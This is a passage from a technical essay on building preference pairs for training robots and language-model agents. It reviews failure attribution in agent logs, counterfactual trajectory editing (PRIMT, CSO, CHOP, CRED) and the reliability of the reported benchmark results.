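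People can resolve the ambiguity by marking the steps. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work in which annotators highlighted key moments in robot runs. This may be quick for a two-second clip, but it takes much longer for long agent logs. Three experts spent a total of 84 hours annotating 184 failed runs for Zhang, Yin and colleagues. That is about 27 minutes per run, compared with three to five seconds for each of Christiano and colleagues' comparisons. The experts often had to check browser histories and visit websites to find out whether information was missing or the agent had overlooked it. They were unsure of 15 to 30 per cent of their annotations and resolved some disagreements only through discussion.

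### Asking a language model where a run failed

Those 184 annotated runs form Who&When, a benchmark for identifying the agent and the step responsible for a failure. They come from 127 systems in which several language-model agents take turns on a task that usually requires looking things up. *StepFinder* (2026), which uses the benchmark, reports that 126 of the runs come from systems assembled by an algorithm and 58 from hand-crafted systems. The runs from algorithm-assembled systems have at most 10 steps, while those from hand-crafted systems have between 5 and 130.

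Zhang, Yin and colleagues tested three ways of having GPT-4o find the mistake in a log: reading the whole log at once, judging one step at a time and stopping at the first mistake, and repeatedly choosing which half of the log contained the mistake. Judging one step at a time worked best, but it identified the right step only 14.2 per cent of the time, averaged over both kinds of system, with and without access to the correct answer. Random guessing scored 19 per cent on the short runs and 4 per cent on the hand-crafted ones. Reading the whole log at once did worse than guessing on the short runs, at 13 to 14 per cent. On runs of more than 90 steps, the accuracy of all three methods fell to nearly zero.

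One reason is that a mistake affects everything after it. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) notes that later steps can look worse than the mistake they inherit, so a method that scores each step separately tends to pick out a consequence instead of the mistake itself. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Who&When. One agent retrieved a correct film ranking at step 12. Another made the decisive mistake at step 16 by overlooking one of the films, but the failure is easiest to see at step 19, where the wrong count appeared.

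Newer models do better with the same kind of prompt. In *ReCast* (2026), GPT-5.6 Luna judged the runs step by step and was right 32 per cent of the time on the algorithm-generated runs and 19 per cent on the hand-crafted ones. GPT-4o had scored 15 to 26 per cent on the algorithm-generated runs and 7 to 9 per cent on the hand-crafted ones.

Prompting the model to reason about causes also helps. *Abduct, Act, Predict* (Weng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) has it go through the three steps of a counterfactual in one response. The paper's code repository, ResearAI's *A2P*, lists a step-level accuracy of 47.46 per cent, 2.85 times the baseline. That puts the baseline at about 17 per cent, close to GPT-4o's results on the short runs, so the reported accuracy probably doesn't apply to long ones.

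DeFA first maps which steps used information from which others. It then lists suspicious steps, traces where their errors came from and where they spread, and has a language model choose the decisive one. The model bases its choice on whether a correct alternative was available at that point and would have led to success, but DeFA does not run the alternative to check. Deng and colleagues compared DeFA with seven other methods on three 2026 models, using all of Who&When and 300 text runs from its much larger successor, Who&When Pro. The table shows the range of exact-step accuracy across the models, in per cent.

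| Method | Who&When | Who&When Pro, text runs |
|---|---|---|
| Whole log at once | 14.7–17.9 | 68.3–71.7 |
| Step by step | 22.3–27.2 | 66.0–71.7 |
| Repeated halving | 31.5–37.5 | 64.3–70.3 |
| DeFA | 48.9–52.7 | 76.3–80.3 |

DeFA beat the strongest alternative by 8 to 10 points on Who&When, but accuracy differs much more between Who&When and Pro. A model that reads the whole log at once is right about a sixth of the time on Who&When and more than two-thirds of the time on Pro.

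The difference probably comes from how the failures arose. *BLADE* (2026) describes the failures in Who&When as natural and those in Pro as injected, meaning that someone deliberately put a mistake into the run. An injected mistake is likely to stand out more than a natural one, which may be one of several in the same run. Pro also accepts more than one answer for some runs, which accounts for part of the difference. The figure of about 50 per cent is more relevant to training pairs made from an agent's real failures, so even the best of these methods would have us edit the wrong step about half the time. Some of those misses may reflect doubtful annotations, given how unsure the annotators were.

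Injection makes large datasets possible. *CatchBench* (2026) reports that Pro contains 12,326 runs from 26 source benchmarks, including image and video tasks. Human-annotated collections are far smaller, with 200 failed runs in AgentErrorBench and 204 in CUAErrorBench, which covers agents that operate a computer.

### Searching by repair

When the environment can restart from a recorded step, we can apply the but-for test directly. *AgenTracer* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) does this for failed runs. A language model receives the run, any error messages and the correct answer, and proposes a small correction to the first step. The system then continues from the corrected step. If it still fails, the search moves on to the next step. The decisive step is the first one whose correction leads to success.

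They also do the reverse, corrupting a randomly chosen step of a successful run and keeping the result if the run then fails. Together, the two procedures produced more than 2,000 labelled runs from six agent systems without human annotators.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues used these runs to train a small model, AgenTracer-8B, to identify the decisive step from a run's text alone. The step reward falls smoothly as the guess gets further from the labelled step, to 0.61 of its full value at one step away and 0.14 at two. On Who&When, the model identified the correct step in 20.7 per cent of hand-crafted runs and 37.3 to 42.9 per cent of the others. Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger general model, came close, with 17 to 19 per cent and 39 to 41 per cent respectively.

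As with the robot's grasp, a re-run can succeed by luck, so some of the search labels may be wrong. Suppose the agent succeeds on one re-run in five even after a correction that makes no difference. If the decisive step is number six, the search first tries correcting five irrelevant steps, and the probability that at least one of these corrections appears to fix the run is $1 - 0.8^5$, or 0.67. The published procedure tries each correction once, so its labels probably fall too early in runs where the agent often succeeds by luck. Repeating each re-run would reduce the problem but require proportionately more computation. Repeating the uncorrected run as well would help show how often the agent succeeds by chance.

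### When no single step is decisive

Suppose the refund agent finds the wrong order at step 1 and then refunds 400 dollars instead of 40 at step 4. If we correct only the order, the customer still gets ten times too much, and if we correct only the amount, the money still goes to the wrong order. Neither correction succeeds alone, so a search over single steps misses both mistakes.

Letting the agent continue from the corrected step can prevent later mistakes. If the wrong order cost 400 dollars, finding the right one may also lead the agent to the right amount. But if the agent misreads the refund policy every time, it will repeat the second mistake. AgenTracer adds no label when every correction fails, so its data leave out such runs. Runs with several mistakes are common. *AgentRx* (2026) counted 295 failures in runs of Magentic-One, the hand-crafted system in Who&When, and 68 per cent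 of the runs had at least two failures. Agents recover from some failures, so not all of these runs would need two corrections.

The test can also miss causes in a successful run. Suppose the agent types 400 dollars by mistake, but it compares the amount with the receipt before paying and also reads the payment system's confirmation screen. If we remove either check, the other still catches the error, so neither looks necessary, even though the run would fail if we removed both.

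Whether a single edit is enough therefore depends on whether we are repairing a failure or spoiling a success.

| | Correct one step of a failed run | Spoil one step of a successful run |
|---|---|---|
| Order and amount must both be right | Neither correction succeeds | Either edit causes failure |
| Either check would catch the error | Either correction succeeds | Neither edit causes failure |

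If no single correction makes a failed run succeed, it may be worth finding a successful run of the same task and corrupting it one step at a time.

We could also search over sets of steps, but the compute required grows quickly. A run of 64 steps has 2,016 pairs, 41,664 groups of three, and $2^{64}$ possible sets in total, or about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$. If tokens are spread evenly across steps in the 131,000-token software-engineering runs mentioned earlier, testing each step once would generate about 4 million tokens, and testing every pair would generate about 176 million.

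A shortlist makes this manageable, since five suspicious steps have only 31 non-empty combinations. We can often use fewer re-runs by correcting all five steps at once. If the run then succeeds, we undo the corrections one at a time and restore any whose removal makes it fail again. That takes six re-runs, provided corrections never do harm and the re-runs are repeatable. For the refund agent, the remaining corrections would be the order and the amount. We could then keep the right order in both runs and vary only the amount, which gives a clean pair from a failure that had no single decisive step.

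Another response is to divide the blame. *Automatic Failure Attribution and Critical Step Prediction Method for Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) divides it among agents using Shapley values, a rule from game theory that averages each participant's contribution over every order in which the participants could join. Under this rule, each of our two mistakes gets half the blame. But two skipped checks, either of which would have prevented a failure, also get half each, so we can't tell from equal shares whether we need to correct one step or both. *POIROT* (2026) introduces a benchmark with compound faults, where a prediction counts only if it identifies the exact set of faulty agents.

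### Choosing a finder

For simulated robots, keyframes are a sensible starting point because they need no training or extra labels, and they let us test 10 to 20 steps instead of the whole run. Attention weights make more sense if a project already trains a model of the robot's motion. On a physical robot, where re-runs are slow and never repeat exactly, I would ask people to highlight the step in short clips, particularly if the mistake could be a smooth motion, such as a grasp in the wrong place.

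There is little need for a finder when a language-model agent's runs last about 10 steps, the environment can be restarted and success can be checked automatically. Testing every step five times then takes only 50 re-runs. On longer runs, a rough guess can still narrow the search. When GPT-4o read whole logs from the hand-crafted systems, it named the exact step only 4 per cent of the time but came within five steps 43 per cent of the time. Testing the 11 steps around the guess would take far fewer re-runs than testing 64, and newer models should guess better. A process reward model can also choose the candidates, as in CSO, a method for training language-model agents.

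If re-runs are impossible, as with live customers, a method like DeFA can identify a candidate step, but someone should check it before using it as training data. For very large volumes of logs, *AgentTrace* traces errors backwards through a causal graph and ranks the likely sources without calling a language model, so it takes little compute to choose which runs to examine more closely.

If we start from a preferred run, we often don't need to find what caused the original preference, because any edit that makes the run less preferred than the original gives a valid pair. For the refund agent, the obvious step to edit first is the one that transfers the money.

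## Editing a preferred trajectory so that it loses

Writing the losing version means changing a number for the refund agent, but changing rows of coordinates for a robot arm. The edited motion has to be slightly worse but still look like something the arm could do. PRIMT uses a language model (GPT-4o in the main experiments) to make these edits.

### How PRIMT makes a losing version

PRIMT starts an edit when its judges clearly prefer one of two runs. One judge is a language model that reads the runs as lists of numbers, and the other is a vision-language model that looks at keyframes. A set of weighted rules combines their votes. If neither judge is confident, PRIMT records no preference.

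Wang and colleagues edit 100-step runs from the MetaWorld tasks. The numbers for each step include the gripper's position, how far it is open, the object's position and the movement the robot commanded.

1. The language model reads the preferred run and names the steps that contributed to the preference. It receives the keyframes as suggestions.
2. It picks one of these steps and changes some of the state and action values there, for example by delaying the gripper or shifting its position a little. The rest of the run stays as recorded, except that the model may smooth the two or three steps on either side so that the motion doesn't jump.
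3. Repeated sampling produces several variants. PRIMT drops those whose edited values are too far from the originals in L1 distance, which is the sum of the absolute differences.
4. The language-model judge compares each remaining variant with the original. It votes several times, with the two runs in random order, and the majority decides. PRIMT keeps a variant only if it loses, and keeps at most five per trajectory.

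The paper illustrates this with a robot that moves a cube to a target. In one edited run, the robot holds the cube longer before releasing it, and in the other, it hesitates briefly before grasping it. Each run's other steps are the same as in the preferred run, so the reward model can learn that a pause where it was added makes the run worse.

### Whether this follows a causal model

Wang and colleagues call the stages abduction, action and prediction, after Pearl's procedure for structural causal models, but these stages have different functions from those in our earlier grasp example.

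| Stage | Pearl's procedure for the grasp | PRIMT |
|---|---|---|
| Abduction | Infer the noise from the recorded success | Infer which steps earned the preference |
| Action | Set the force to 0.5 | Change state and action values around one step |
| Prediction | Compute whether the grasp would succeed | Ask a judge which run is better |

In the notation of the causal model, PRIMT uses the label equation $g$ but never the environment's equation $f$, so it does not compute how the robot's changed movement would have affected the cube.

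We can still defend the causal language in a narrower sense. If we treat every number in the run as a separate input to the judgement, changing a few numbers and asking the judge again is an intervention on the label. This resembles the controlled changes to text features that Kobalczyk and van der Schaar recommend. Such an intervention can show that a judge penalizes pauses, but not what a pause would have led to.

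Even in this narrower sense, the same judge should assess the original and edited pairs. PRIMT instead labels the original pair by using rules to combine the outputs of both judges, and checks the edited pair with the language model alone.

### When the old suffix still fits

Suppose the edit covers steps $t$ to $t+k$, and primes mark the edited values. The recorded suffix is still correct if

$$f(s'_{t+k}, a'_{t+k}, u_{t+k+1}) = s_{t+k+1}$$

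The edited part must end in the same state that the original run had reached at that point. From there, the same actions and noise produce the same states. The state must include everything that affects what comes next, such as a refund awaiting approval.

A hesitation before a grasp can meet this condition. The cube sits still while the gripper waits above it, and the grasp then proceeds as before. The only difficulty is that a three-step pause delays everything after it by three steps, so a 100-step run loses its last three. If the robot released the cube at step 99 of the original, the edited run ends with the cube still in the gripper.

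Alternatively, the later steps can keep their original numbers, but then the arm has to catch up. If it was moving at a constant speed and has three smoothing steps to make up for a three-step pause, it must move twice as fast during those steps, which its motors may not be able to do. The pause also matters if the cube is on a conveyor belt or in someone's hand.

Shifting the gripper's position is riskier. In the example below, the edit moves the gripper 6 centimetres to one side just as it closes, and smoothing brings it back over the next two steps.

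| Step | Recorded run | Edited run with the old suffix | What would really happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 | Gripper open, at the cube | Gripper open, 3 cm to the side | Gripper open, 3 cm to the side |
| 42 | Gripper closes on the cube | Gripper closes 6 cm to the side | Gripper closes on nothing |
| 43 | Cube is 2 cm up | Cube is 2 cm up, gripper 3 cm to the side | Cube is on the table |
| 44 | Cube is 4 cm up | Cube is 4 cm up, gripper back in line | Cube is on the table |
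| End | Cube is at the target | Cube is at the target | Cube is on the table |

The edited run is impossible because the cube rises before anything holds it. A judge who sees the cube reach the target may call the runs equally good, and PRIMT would then discard the edit even though the edited run should have clearly lost.

If the judge does mark the edited run as worse, the impossible cube heights may do limited damage. When the reward model scores each step separately, the shared steps cancel out, as with the refund pair, so the heights don't affect the comparison. Training still moves the scores of the edited steps in the right direction. This no longer holds if the reward model processes several steps together, because the same later step can then get a different score after an edit.

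Reusing the old suffix also fails if the edit's real consequences would have reversed the label. Suppose a robot carrying coffee across a room turns too fast and spills a little, but its run is still preferred to one in which the cup was dropped. An edit slows the robot down before the turn. With the old suffix, the edited run has the same spill and a slower turn, so it loses to the original. In reality, the slower turn would have prevented the spill and the edited run would have won, so a reward model trained on this pair learns to penalise caution.

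For language-model agents, the risk that an edit will contradict later steps depends mostly on whether the edited step returns information. If we change a search query at step 3, the results recorded at step 4 are still those for the original query. Changing the last message to a customer avoids this problem because no steps follow it. Changing the refund is nearly as safe because only the email follows it.

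Before training begins, PRIMT has a language model write programs that generate starting trajectories, and it instructs the model to make the commanded movements match the changes in the gripper's position and opening. PRIMT does not apply this rule to edited trajectories. If it did, the rule would catch a gripper that moves without a command, but it would miss the rising cube because it does not cover the object.

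### What counts as a small edit

L1 distance is easy to compute but weights all numbers equally. In PRIMT's format for generating MetaWorld trajectories, position coordinates and the gripper's opening both range from 0 to 1. Opening a closed gripper for one step therefore adds 1 to the distance, while moving the arm by 5 per cent of its range along one axis adds only 0.05. A limit strict enough to keep shifts in position small would rule out an edit that makes the robot drop the cube, even though most people would call that a single mistake.

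If we insert a pause and then compare the runs step by step, every later step at which the arm is moving counts as changed. To count the pause as one edit, we first have to line up the matching parts of the runs.

Another approach is to count features. Peng, Netanyahu and colleagues (2023), in *Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation*, did this for robots that fail in unfamiliar scenes, such as a robot that has learned to fetch ceramic mugs and crashes when it has to fetch a glass one. The user demonstrates the right behaviour once. The system then looks for the smallest change to the scene that would have made the robot's own policy act in the same way:

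$$\min_{\Delta\phi} \sum_{i,j} \mathbb{1}\big[\Phi(s_0)_i^j \neq \Phi(s_0^{\text{cf}})_i^j\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad |a_t^{\text{cf}} - a_t^{h}| < \epsilon \ \text{ for all } t$$

Here $\Phi(s_0)_i^j$ is feature $j$ of object $i$ in the starting scene, such as the mug's material, and $\Delta\phi$ is the change to these features. The actions $a_t^h$ come from the user's demonstration, and $a_t^{\text{cf}}$ are the policy's actions in the changed scene. Turning the glass mug into a ceramic one counts as one change, however many pixels it affects.

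The policy then runs from the edited scene, so the new trajectory contains no old steps that could be inconsistent with the edit. But every later step may differ from the failed run, so although the edit is small, the pair doesn't isolate one step of the agent's behaviour. The method also needs a list of features and a way to edit them in an image. Peng and colleagues search the possible changes exhaustively. Their most complex environment has 29 shapes and 81 colours, which gives 108 ways to change either the shape or the colour of one object and 2,240 ways to change both.

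In a study with 20 participants and 240 responses, seeing the counterfactual run made people significantly better at identifying what had caused the failure than watching the failed run alone. Participants could also usually tell whether the cause should matter. When the task depended on the changed feature, such as reaching a goal of a particular colour, they rejected the counterfactual 79 per cent of the time. People can therefore judge whether a difference is relevant to what they want, which a search over edits cannot do.

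The most useful edit is the smallest one that still clearly loses. Refunding 41 dollars instead of 40 is a mistake, but a reviewer may not care about one dollar. If the reward difference is only 0.2, the Bradley-Terry model gives the original a 55 per cent chance of winning, so a single label would be wrong almost half the time.

### When the author is also the judge

In PRIMT, GPT-4o both proposes and confirms the edit using the same lists of numbers, so it will probably miss the same things when confirming the edit as when proposing it.

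Wang and colleagues found such blind spots in the door-opening task. The language model rated the hinge-side grasp equal to the grasp on the handle. In another pair, it judged that both robots had opened the door when only one had. The vision-language model judged both pairs correctly.

The language model would therefore probably label an edit that moved the gripper to the hinge side as a tie, and PRIMT would drop it. A pause is easier to spot in a list of coordinates, so the check may favour edits to timing over edits to contact, even though a bad grasp usually matters more than a short pause. Both published examples are edits to timing, but two are too few to establish a pattern.

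There is also some evidence that the judge is weakest on pairs like these. Wang and colleagues compared its labels with those of human experts on 200 pairs of button-pressing runs. Its accuracy generally rose with the difference in volatility between the runs, where volatility measures how much the motion changes from step to step:

$$\text{TrjVol}(\tau) = \frac{1}{T-2} \sum_{t=2}^{T-1} \lVert x_{t+1} - 2x_t + x_{t-1} \rVert_2$$

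A small edit barely changes this average. Shifting one coordinate by 0.05 at one step of an otherwise steady 100-step run changes the volatility by only 0.002. However, two runs that match except for a few numbers might be easier to compare than two unrelated runs with similar volatility. The paper reports label accuracy for ordinary pairs but not for edited ones, so we don't know how often the check is wrong on those.

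Asking the judge several times reduces random errors, but it won't correct a mistaken belief that the author and the judge share. For example, suppose 30 per cent of proposed edits don't make the run worse. If an independent judge accepts 90 per cent of the edits that do make it worse and 20 per cent of those that don't, 9 per cent of the accepted pairs are mislabelled. If the judge shares the author's mistakes and accepts 80 per cent of the edits that don't make the run worse, 28 per cent are mislabelled, compared with 30 per cent with no check.

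A judge model from another company may help, but if it reads the same coordinates, it can miss the same bad grasp. An independent check needs different evidence. In a simulator, we can run the edited actions and show images of the result to a vision-language model, which would also reveal a cube that never left the table. Simulated benchmarks usually have a known reward that can determine the label, but we would not have one in the applications where we need preference learning.

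Raters can check a random sample of pairs without knowing which run in each pair was edited. If they find no wrong labels in 300 pairs, the true error rate is below about 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. Wang and colleagues estimate that human labels cost 5 to 10 cents each on crowdsourcing platforms, so this check would cost 15 to 30 dollars, or possibly more if the raters need training.

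### Improving a run, or asking people to choose

RL-SaLLM-F, one of the methods that Wang and colleagues compare with PRIMT, edits in the opposite direction. When two runs are hard to tell apart, a language model writes an improved version, and the method labels the new version the winner without checking it.

The assumption that the generated run always wins is stronger than it may appear, because improving a motion is usually harder than spoiling it. For example, a robot arm can miss a cube in many more ways than it can pick one up. Wang and colleagues found that RL-SaLLM-F learned slowly at first on ManiSkill, a set of robot-arm tasks with more state and action variables than MetaWorld, and they attribute this to the assumption. Their explanation is plausible, but the comparison doesn't isolate the assumption's effect because the two methods also differ in other ways.

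For language-model agents, *Sample-Efficient Online Learning in LM Agents via Hindsight Trajectory Rewriting* describes ECHO, a method that changes the goal as well. A language model looks at a failed attempt, identifies another goal that the agent could have reached, and writes an optimised trajectory for it. If our support agent opened the wrong order, the attempt might still yield a good example of how to look up that order's delivery date. ECHO makes use of failures, but it teaches the agent about a different task from the one the customer asked for.

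CHOP doesn't assume a winner at all. Seneviratne, An and colleagues (2026), in *CHOP*, started from SCAND, a dataset of recorded robot navigation. For each camera image, they drew four short paths on the ground:

- the path that the robot took;
- the same path rotated clockwise by a random angle;
- the same path rotated counterclockwise by a random angle;
- a longer or shorter path, towards the left or right if an annotator favoured one side.

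Annotators compared the paths two at a time and chose the safer or more appropriate one, considering obstacles, nearby people and progress towards the goal. Each image had four paths, which make six pairs, so the 187,920 images yielded 1,127,520 comparisons. Eight people annotated the data, with two independently judging each scene. They agreed 79.3 per cent of the time, and Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.72. Training excluded pairs they marked as equally good or both bad.

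CHOP avoids the suffix problem because each path is a short plan drawn on one image, with no recorded events after it. The annotator has to imagine what would follow, including how pedestrians would react. CHOP keeps the scene the same but varies the whole plan, so its pairs are not minimal. Rotating a path by 20 degrees moves every point after the start, and a point 3 metres ahead moves by about 1 metre.

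Seneviratne and colleagues then adapted three navigation policies in two ways. One version of each policy learned to imitate the path that won the most comparisons. The other learned from a reward model trained on all the comparisons. The reward model matched human preferences on 83 per cent of new pairs. The baseline learned from the recorded paths alone.

On held-out recordings, imitating the winning paths reduced near-collisions by an average of 50 per cent, and using the reward model reduced them by 53 per cent. In tests on a four-legged robot, with 45 trials per version, the baseline reached its goal in 20 per cent of trials, imitation of the winning paths in 49 per cent, and the reward model in 56 per cent. The two CHOP versions differed by only three trials on the robot, which is weak evidence that the reward model is better.

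Despite the average gain, one of the policies, ViNT, had more collisions or safety interventions than its baseline in two of the three test scenarios when it imitated the winning paths. Because the baseline had no human preference labels, we also can't tell how much of the gain came from the rotated paths and how much from over a million human judgements. Still, people sometimes chose an alternative over the operator's path, and a method that always treats the recorded run as the winner would miss this.

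### Imagining different preferences

CRED changes what the person might want and then works out how the robot would behave. Tung, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *CRED*, assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as path length and distance travelled on grass:

$$R(\tau) = w^\top \Phi(\tau)$$

CRED keeps a probability distribution over the weights $w$. Before each question, it samples many possible weights and selects a few that differ strongly from one another. For each of these, it generates a trajectory that would be best if those weights were the true ones. It then shows the person the pair whose answer should reduce the uncertainty most:

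$$\max_{\tau^1, \tau^2} \; H(w) - \mathbb{E}_{\ell}\big[H(w \mid \ell)\big]$$

where $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and $\ell$ is the person's answer. CRED also searches for a setting in which the question is most informative, for example by changing the terrain or moving objects on a table.

We can compare this with our refund edit. Suppose we consider our two earlier reward models, one for the amount and one for friendliness, equally likely at first. The table gives the probability that the first run in each pair wins and the information we expect from the answer.

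| Pair | If the amount matters | If friendliness matters | Information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run A and run B | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0 |
| Run A and A′ (wrong amount) | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| Right amount with a curt email, and wrong amount with a friendly one | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.47 |

The last pair is the kind CRED searches for. The two hypotheses predict opposite winners for it, so it separates them more than three times as well as the single-step edit does.

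But this advantage depends on having listed the right features. If the reviewer preferred curt emails for a reason we hadn't considered, such as the time they take to read, a win for the first run would wrongly count as evidence about the amount. A and A′ differ only in the amount, so their label is evidence about the amount whatever else the reviewer cares about. *CRED* (Tung, Hayes and Roncone, 2025), which presents an earlier version of the method, explicitly assumes that the features are given and the robot only has to learn their weights.

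When the features are known, CRED works well. With ten simulated users per task, the correlation between the learned and true rewards was 0.998 in a lunar-landing game, 0.979 in a tabletop task and 0.906 in navigation. A comparison method that generates runs from the current best estimate of the reward, with some random exploration, levelled off at around 0.6.

Tung and colleagues also tested CRED with 25 people, who answered six questions per task with each method. The table gives the median correlation between the learned reward and the intended one.

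| Method | Tabletop | Navigation |
|---|---|---|
| CRED | 0.97 | 0.78 |
| Random runs in random environments | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| Runs from the current best estimate | 0.51 | 0.38 |

All of CRED's advantages here were statistically significant except the one over random runs in the tabletop task. Participants also found its questions easier to answer. However, the researchers had told participants which behaviour to prefer, such as keeping the robot arm away from electronics. The study therefore shows how efficiently CRED recovers a preference that fits its list of features, but people's own preferences may fit that list less well.

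CRED's trajectories come from a planner or a trained policy, so each one is computed as a whole for its environment and has no leftover suffix. This takes more computation than editing a few numbers, because CRED must generate several trajectories for every environment it considers.

### Accepting an edit

PRIMT's size limit and label check are a reasonable start. Before using an edited run as training data, we should check four things.

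1. The edit is small. Count the features that changed, and compare each change with the normal range of that feature. If the edit adds or removes steps, line up the matching parts first. Among the edits that lose clearly, choose the smallest.
2. The edited run could have happened. Where possible, play the edited actions in a simulator or a test account, and keep the old suffix only if the run returns to the recorded state. In a text log, look for later amounts, search results or confirmations that depend on the old value.
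3. An independent judge agrees that the edited run is worse. The judge should not know which run is the edited one, and should have evidence that the author of the edit lacked. People should check at least a random sample.
4. The edit leaves no visible trace apart from the intended mistake. In PRIMT, every edited run loses to its original, so a reward model could learn to penalise signs of editing, such as an unnaturally smooth stretch of motion.

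Run A′ passes the first check because only the amount changes. It passes the second if the payment system sends 400 dollars without approval. A reviewer with access to the order can confirm the label. For the last check, we should look at how the system writes amounts, since "400" would stand out in a log where every other refund is written like "40.00".

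## Repairing a failed run and re-running it to check the outcome

Failed runs can also supply training pairs if we edit them so that they succeed. When we can restart the agent after the edit, we see what actually follows instead of keeping old steps that may no longer fit. Li, Zeng and colleagues (2026) train language-model agents this way in *Verified Critical Step Optimization for LLM Agents* and call the method Critical Step Optimization (CSO).

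### How CSO turns a failure into a pair

Suppose our refund agent finds the order, reads the policy and then refunds $400 instead of $40. CSO would process this run as follows.

1. The policy attempts tasks with known answers, and CSO keeps the runs that fail.
2. At every step of a failed run, a stronger model (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) reads the history up to that point and proposes five actions of its own. At step 4, some of these would presumably refund 40 dollars.
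3. A process reward model scores the policy's action and the five alternatives from 0 to 1. This is also Claude 3.7 Sonnet, prompted with a rubric in which correct code counts for 35 per cent and relevance to the task for 25 per cent. A step becomes a candidate if

$$r_t^{\text{policy}} < 0.45 \quad \text{and} \quad \max_j r_{t,j}^{\text{expert}} > 0.65$$

4. CSO replaces the policy's action with each alternative that scored above 0.65. The policy then finishes each new run by itself.
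5. CSO keeps the alternatives whose runs end in success.
6. Each of these becomes the preferred action in a pair, and the policy's original action becomes the rejected one. Both follow the same history, and the policy trains on them with DPO.

Step 4 matters because a run the expert finished might depend on skills the policy lacks. If the policy can finish the run itself, it can at least follow up on the alternative move.

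### Results on two benchmarks

The policy was CK-Pro-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters that Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Kernel-Pro*, trained for web research. Li and colleagues tested it on GAIA-Text-103, a set of 103 questions that need several steps and tools, and on XBench-DeepSearch, a set of 100 web-research tasks. They compared CSO with three other ways of building preference pairs:

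- ETO pairs an expert's successful run with the policy's failed run and compares the runs as wholes.
- Step-DPO uses the same process reward model to build a pair at every step, without checking outcomes.
- IPR pairs steps from successful runs with corresponding steps from failed ones. In the original version, *Watch Every Step! LLM Agent Learning via Iterative Step-Level Process Refinement* (2024), the reward for a step comes from sampling many continuations.

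| Method | GAIA-Text-103 (%) | XBench (%) | CSO's lead on GAIA, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 35.9 | 23 | 2.0 |
| ETO | 38.9 | 22 | 1.5 |
| Step-DPO | 38.9 | 25 | 1.5 |
| IPR | 44.6 | 24 | 0.7 |
| CSO | 49.5 | 29 | |

The last column is our own calculation. With 103 questions, the standard error of CSO's score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.495 \times 0.505}{103}} \approx 0.049$$

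or about 5 points, and the difference between two such scores has a standard error of about 7 points if their errors are independent. Only the 13.6-point gain over the starting model reaches two standard errors. The 6-point gain on XBench is about one.

This is somewhat too strict, because every method answered the same questions and Li and colleagues based their results on three runs. A question-by-question comparison might well show that CSO beats ETO and Step-DPO, but it probably wouldn't show that CSO beats IPR. CSO's score corresponds to about 51 correct answers and IPR's to about 46. Even if CSO correctly answered the same 46 questions as IPR and five more, a sign test would give a p-value of 0.06.

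The starting score of 35.9 per cent is also lower than the 43.7 per cent that Fang and colleagues had reported for the same model on the same questions. Measured against their figure, CSO's gain would fall to about 6 points. They later reported that a further-trained version scored 36.2 per cent after a firewall change disrupted the agent's access to Bing. Something similar may explain the low starting score in the CSO paper, which warns that web search can make results differ from those published earlier. If so, a change in search access affected scores more than the choice between CSO and IPR did.

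CSO held up better than ETO over repeated rounds of training on the updated policy's new failures. On GAIA's easiest questions, ETO improved at first but had fallen below the starting model by the third round. Li and colleagues attribute the decline to ETO's comparison of whole runs, which penalises every step of a failed run equally, including the correct ones. CSO reached 61.5 per cent by the second round and stayed there, while IPR levelled off at 56.4 per cent. This set has only 39 questions, so CSO led IPR by two questions.

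The gains don't depend on one particular expert. The starting model scored 46.2 per cent on the same easy questions. CSO raised this to 53.8 per cent with GPT-4.1 as the expert instead of Claude, and to 56.4 per cent with Qwen3-235B, an open model.

### What each filter contributes

CSO filters alternatives twice, first by score and then by outcome. Li and colleagues removed each filter in turn.

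| Filters | Pairs | GAIA-Text-103 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Score and outcome | 671 | 49.5 |
| Outcome only | 1,967 | 48.5 |
| Score only | 4,126 | 43.6 |

Dropping the process reward model lowered the score by about one question, so its main use is to reduce the number of re-runs. The score fell by about six questions without the outcome check, even though six times as many pairs were left. We would expect this if many high-scoring alternatives don't help, although a difference of six questions is within sampling error.

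Li and colleagues say that CSO needs supervision on only 16 per cent of steps. This figure seems to be the share of high-scoring alternatives that passed the outcome check, since 671 of 4,126 is 16 per cent. The share of all steps would be smaller.

They also varied whether the expert or the policy supplied each action. Pairing the expert's successful action with the policy's failed one gave the 49.5 per cent above. Taking both actions from the expert gave 46.6 per cent, and taking both from the policy gave 42.7 per cent. This ordering makes sense, because a policy learns little about its own mistakes from an expert's mistakes, and its own successes may be mediocre. But the scores are only three to seven questions apart.

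Not counting the sampling of the policy's own runs, one round of CSO used about 168 million tokens, 19 per cent more than Step-DPO's 141 million. ETO used 212 million because it needs complete expert runs. The breakdown for CSO includes scoring and re-runs but not the five expert proposals at every step, so the real overhead may be higher.

### A success after the edit may be luck

CSO keeps an alternative after a single successful re-run, so it has the same weakness as AgenTracer's search for the decisive step. If the policy succeeds one time in five whichever action it takes next, and all five alternatives score above 0.65, there is a 0.67 probability that at least one branch succeeds, as in our earlier example. When one does, CSO records a verified critical step where the choice of action made no difference. A failed run with five such steps has 25 branches, and at least one of them would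 almost certainly succeed.

In *MASIF*, Huang, Narechania and Sinha (2026) measured how often this kind of luck occurs. They restored failed runs of several multi-agent systems to a step that contained an error, then resumed them with that step either unchanged or corrected. The table shows five of their seven set-ups. We calculated the last column by assuming that every failed run has the average recovery rate.

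| System and benchmark | Success, step unchanged (%) | Success, step corrected (%) | At least one success in five unchanged re-runs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT, general knowledge | 1.0 | 47.2 | 5 |
| Magentic-One, GAIA | 2.7 | 7.6 | 13 |
| MrlX, web research | 9.5 | 5.8 | 39 |
| MathChat, olympiad problems | 28.0 | 51.0 | 81 |
| MathChat, school mathematics | 42.1 | 49.4 | 93 |

One in five is therefore a realistic rate for some agents and much too high for others. In the school mathematics runs, looking only at corrected steps would suggest that the corrections rescued half the failures, but the agent would have recovered from most of those without them.

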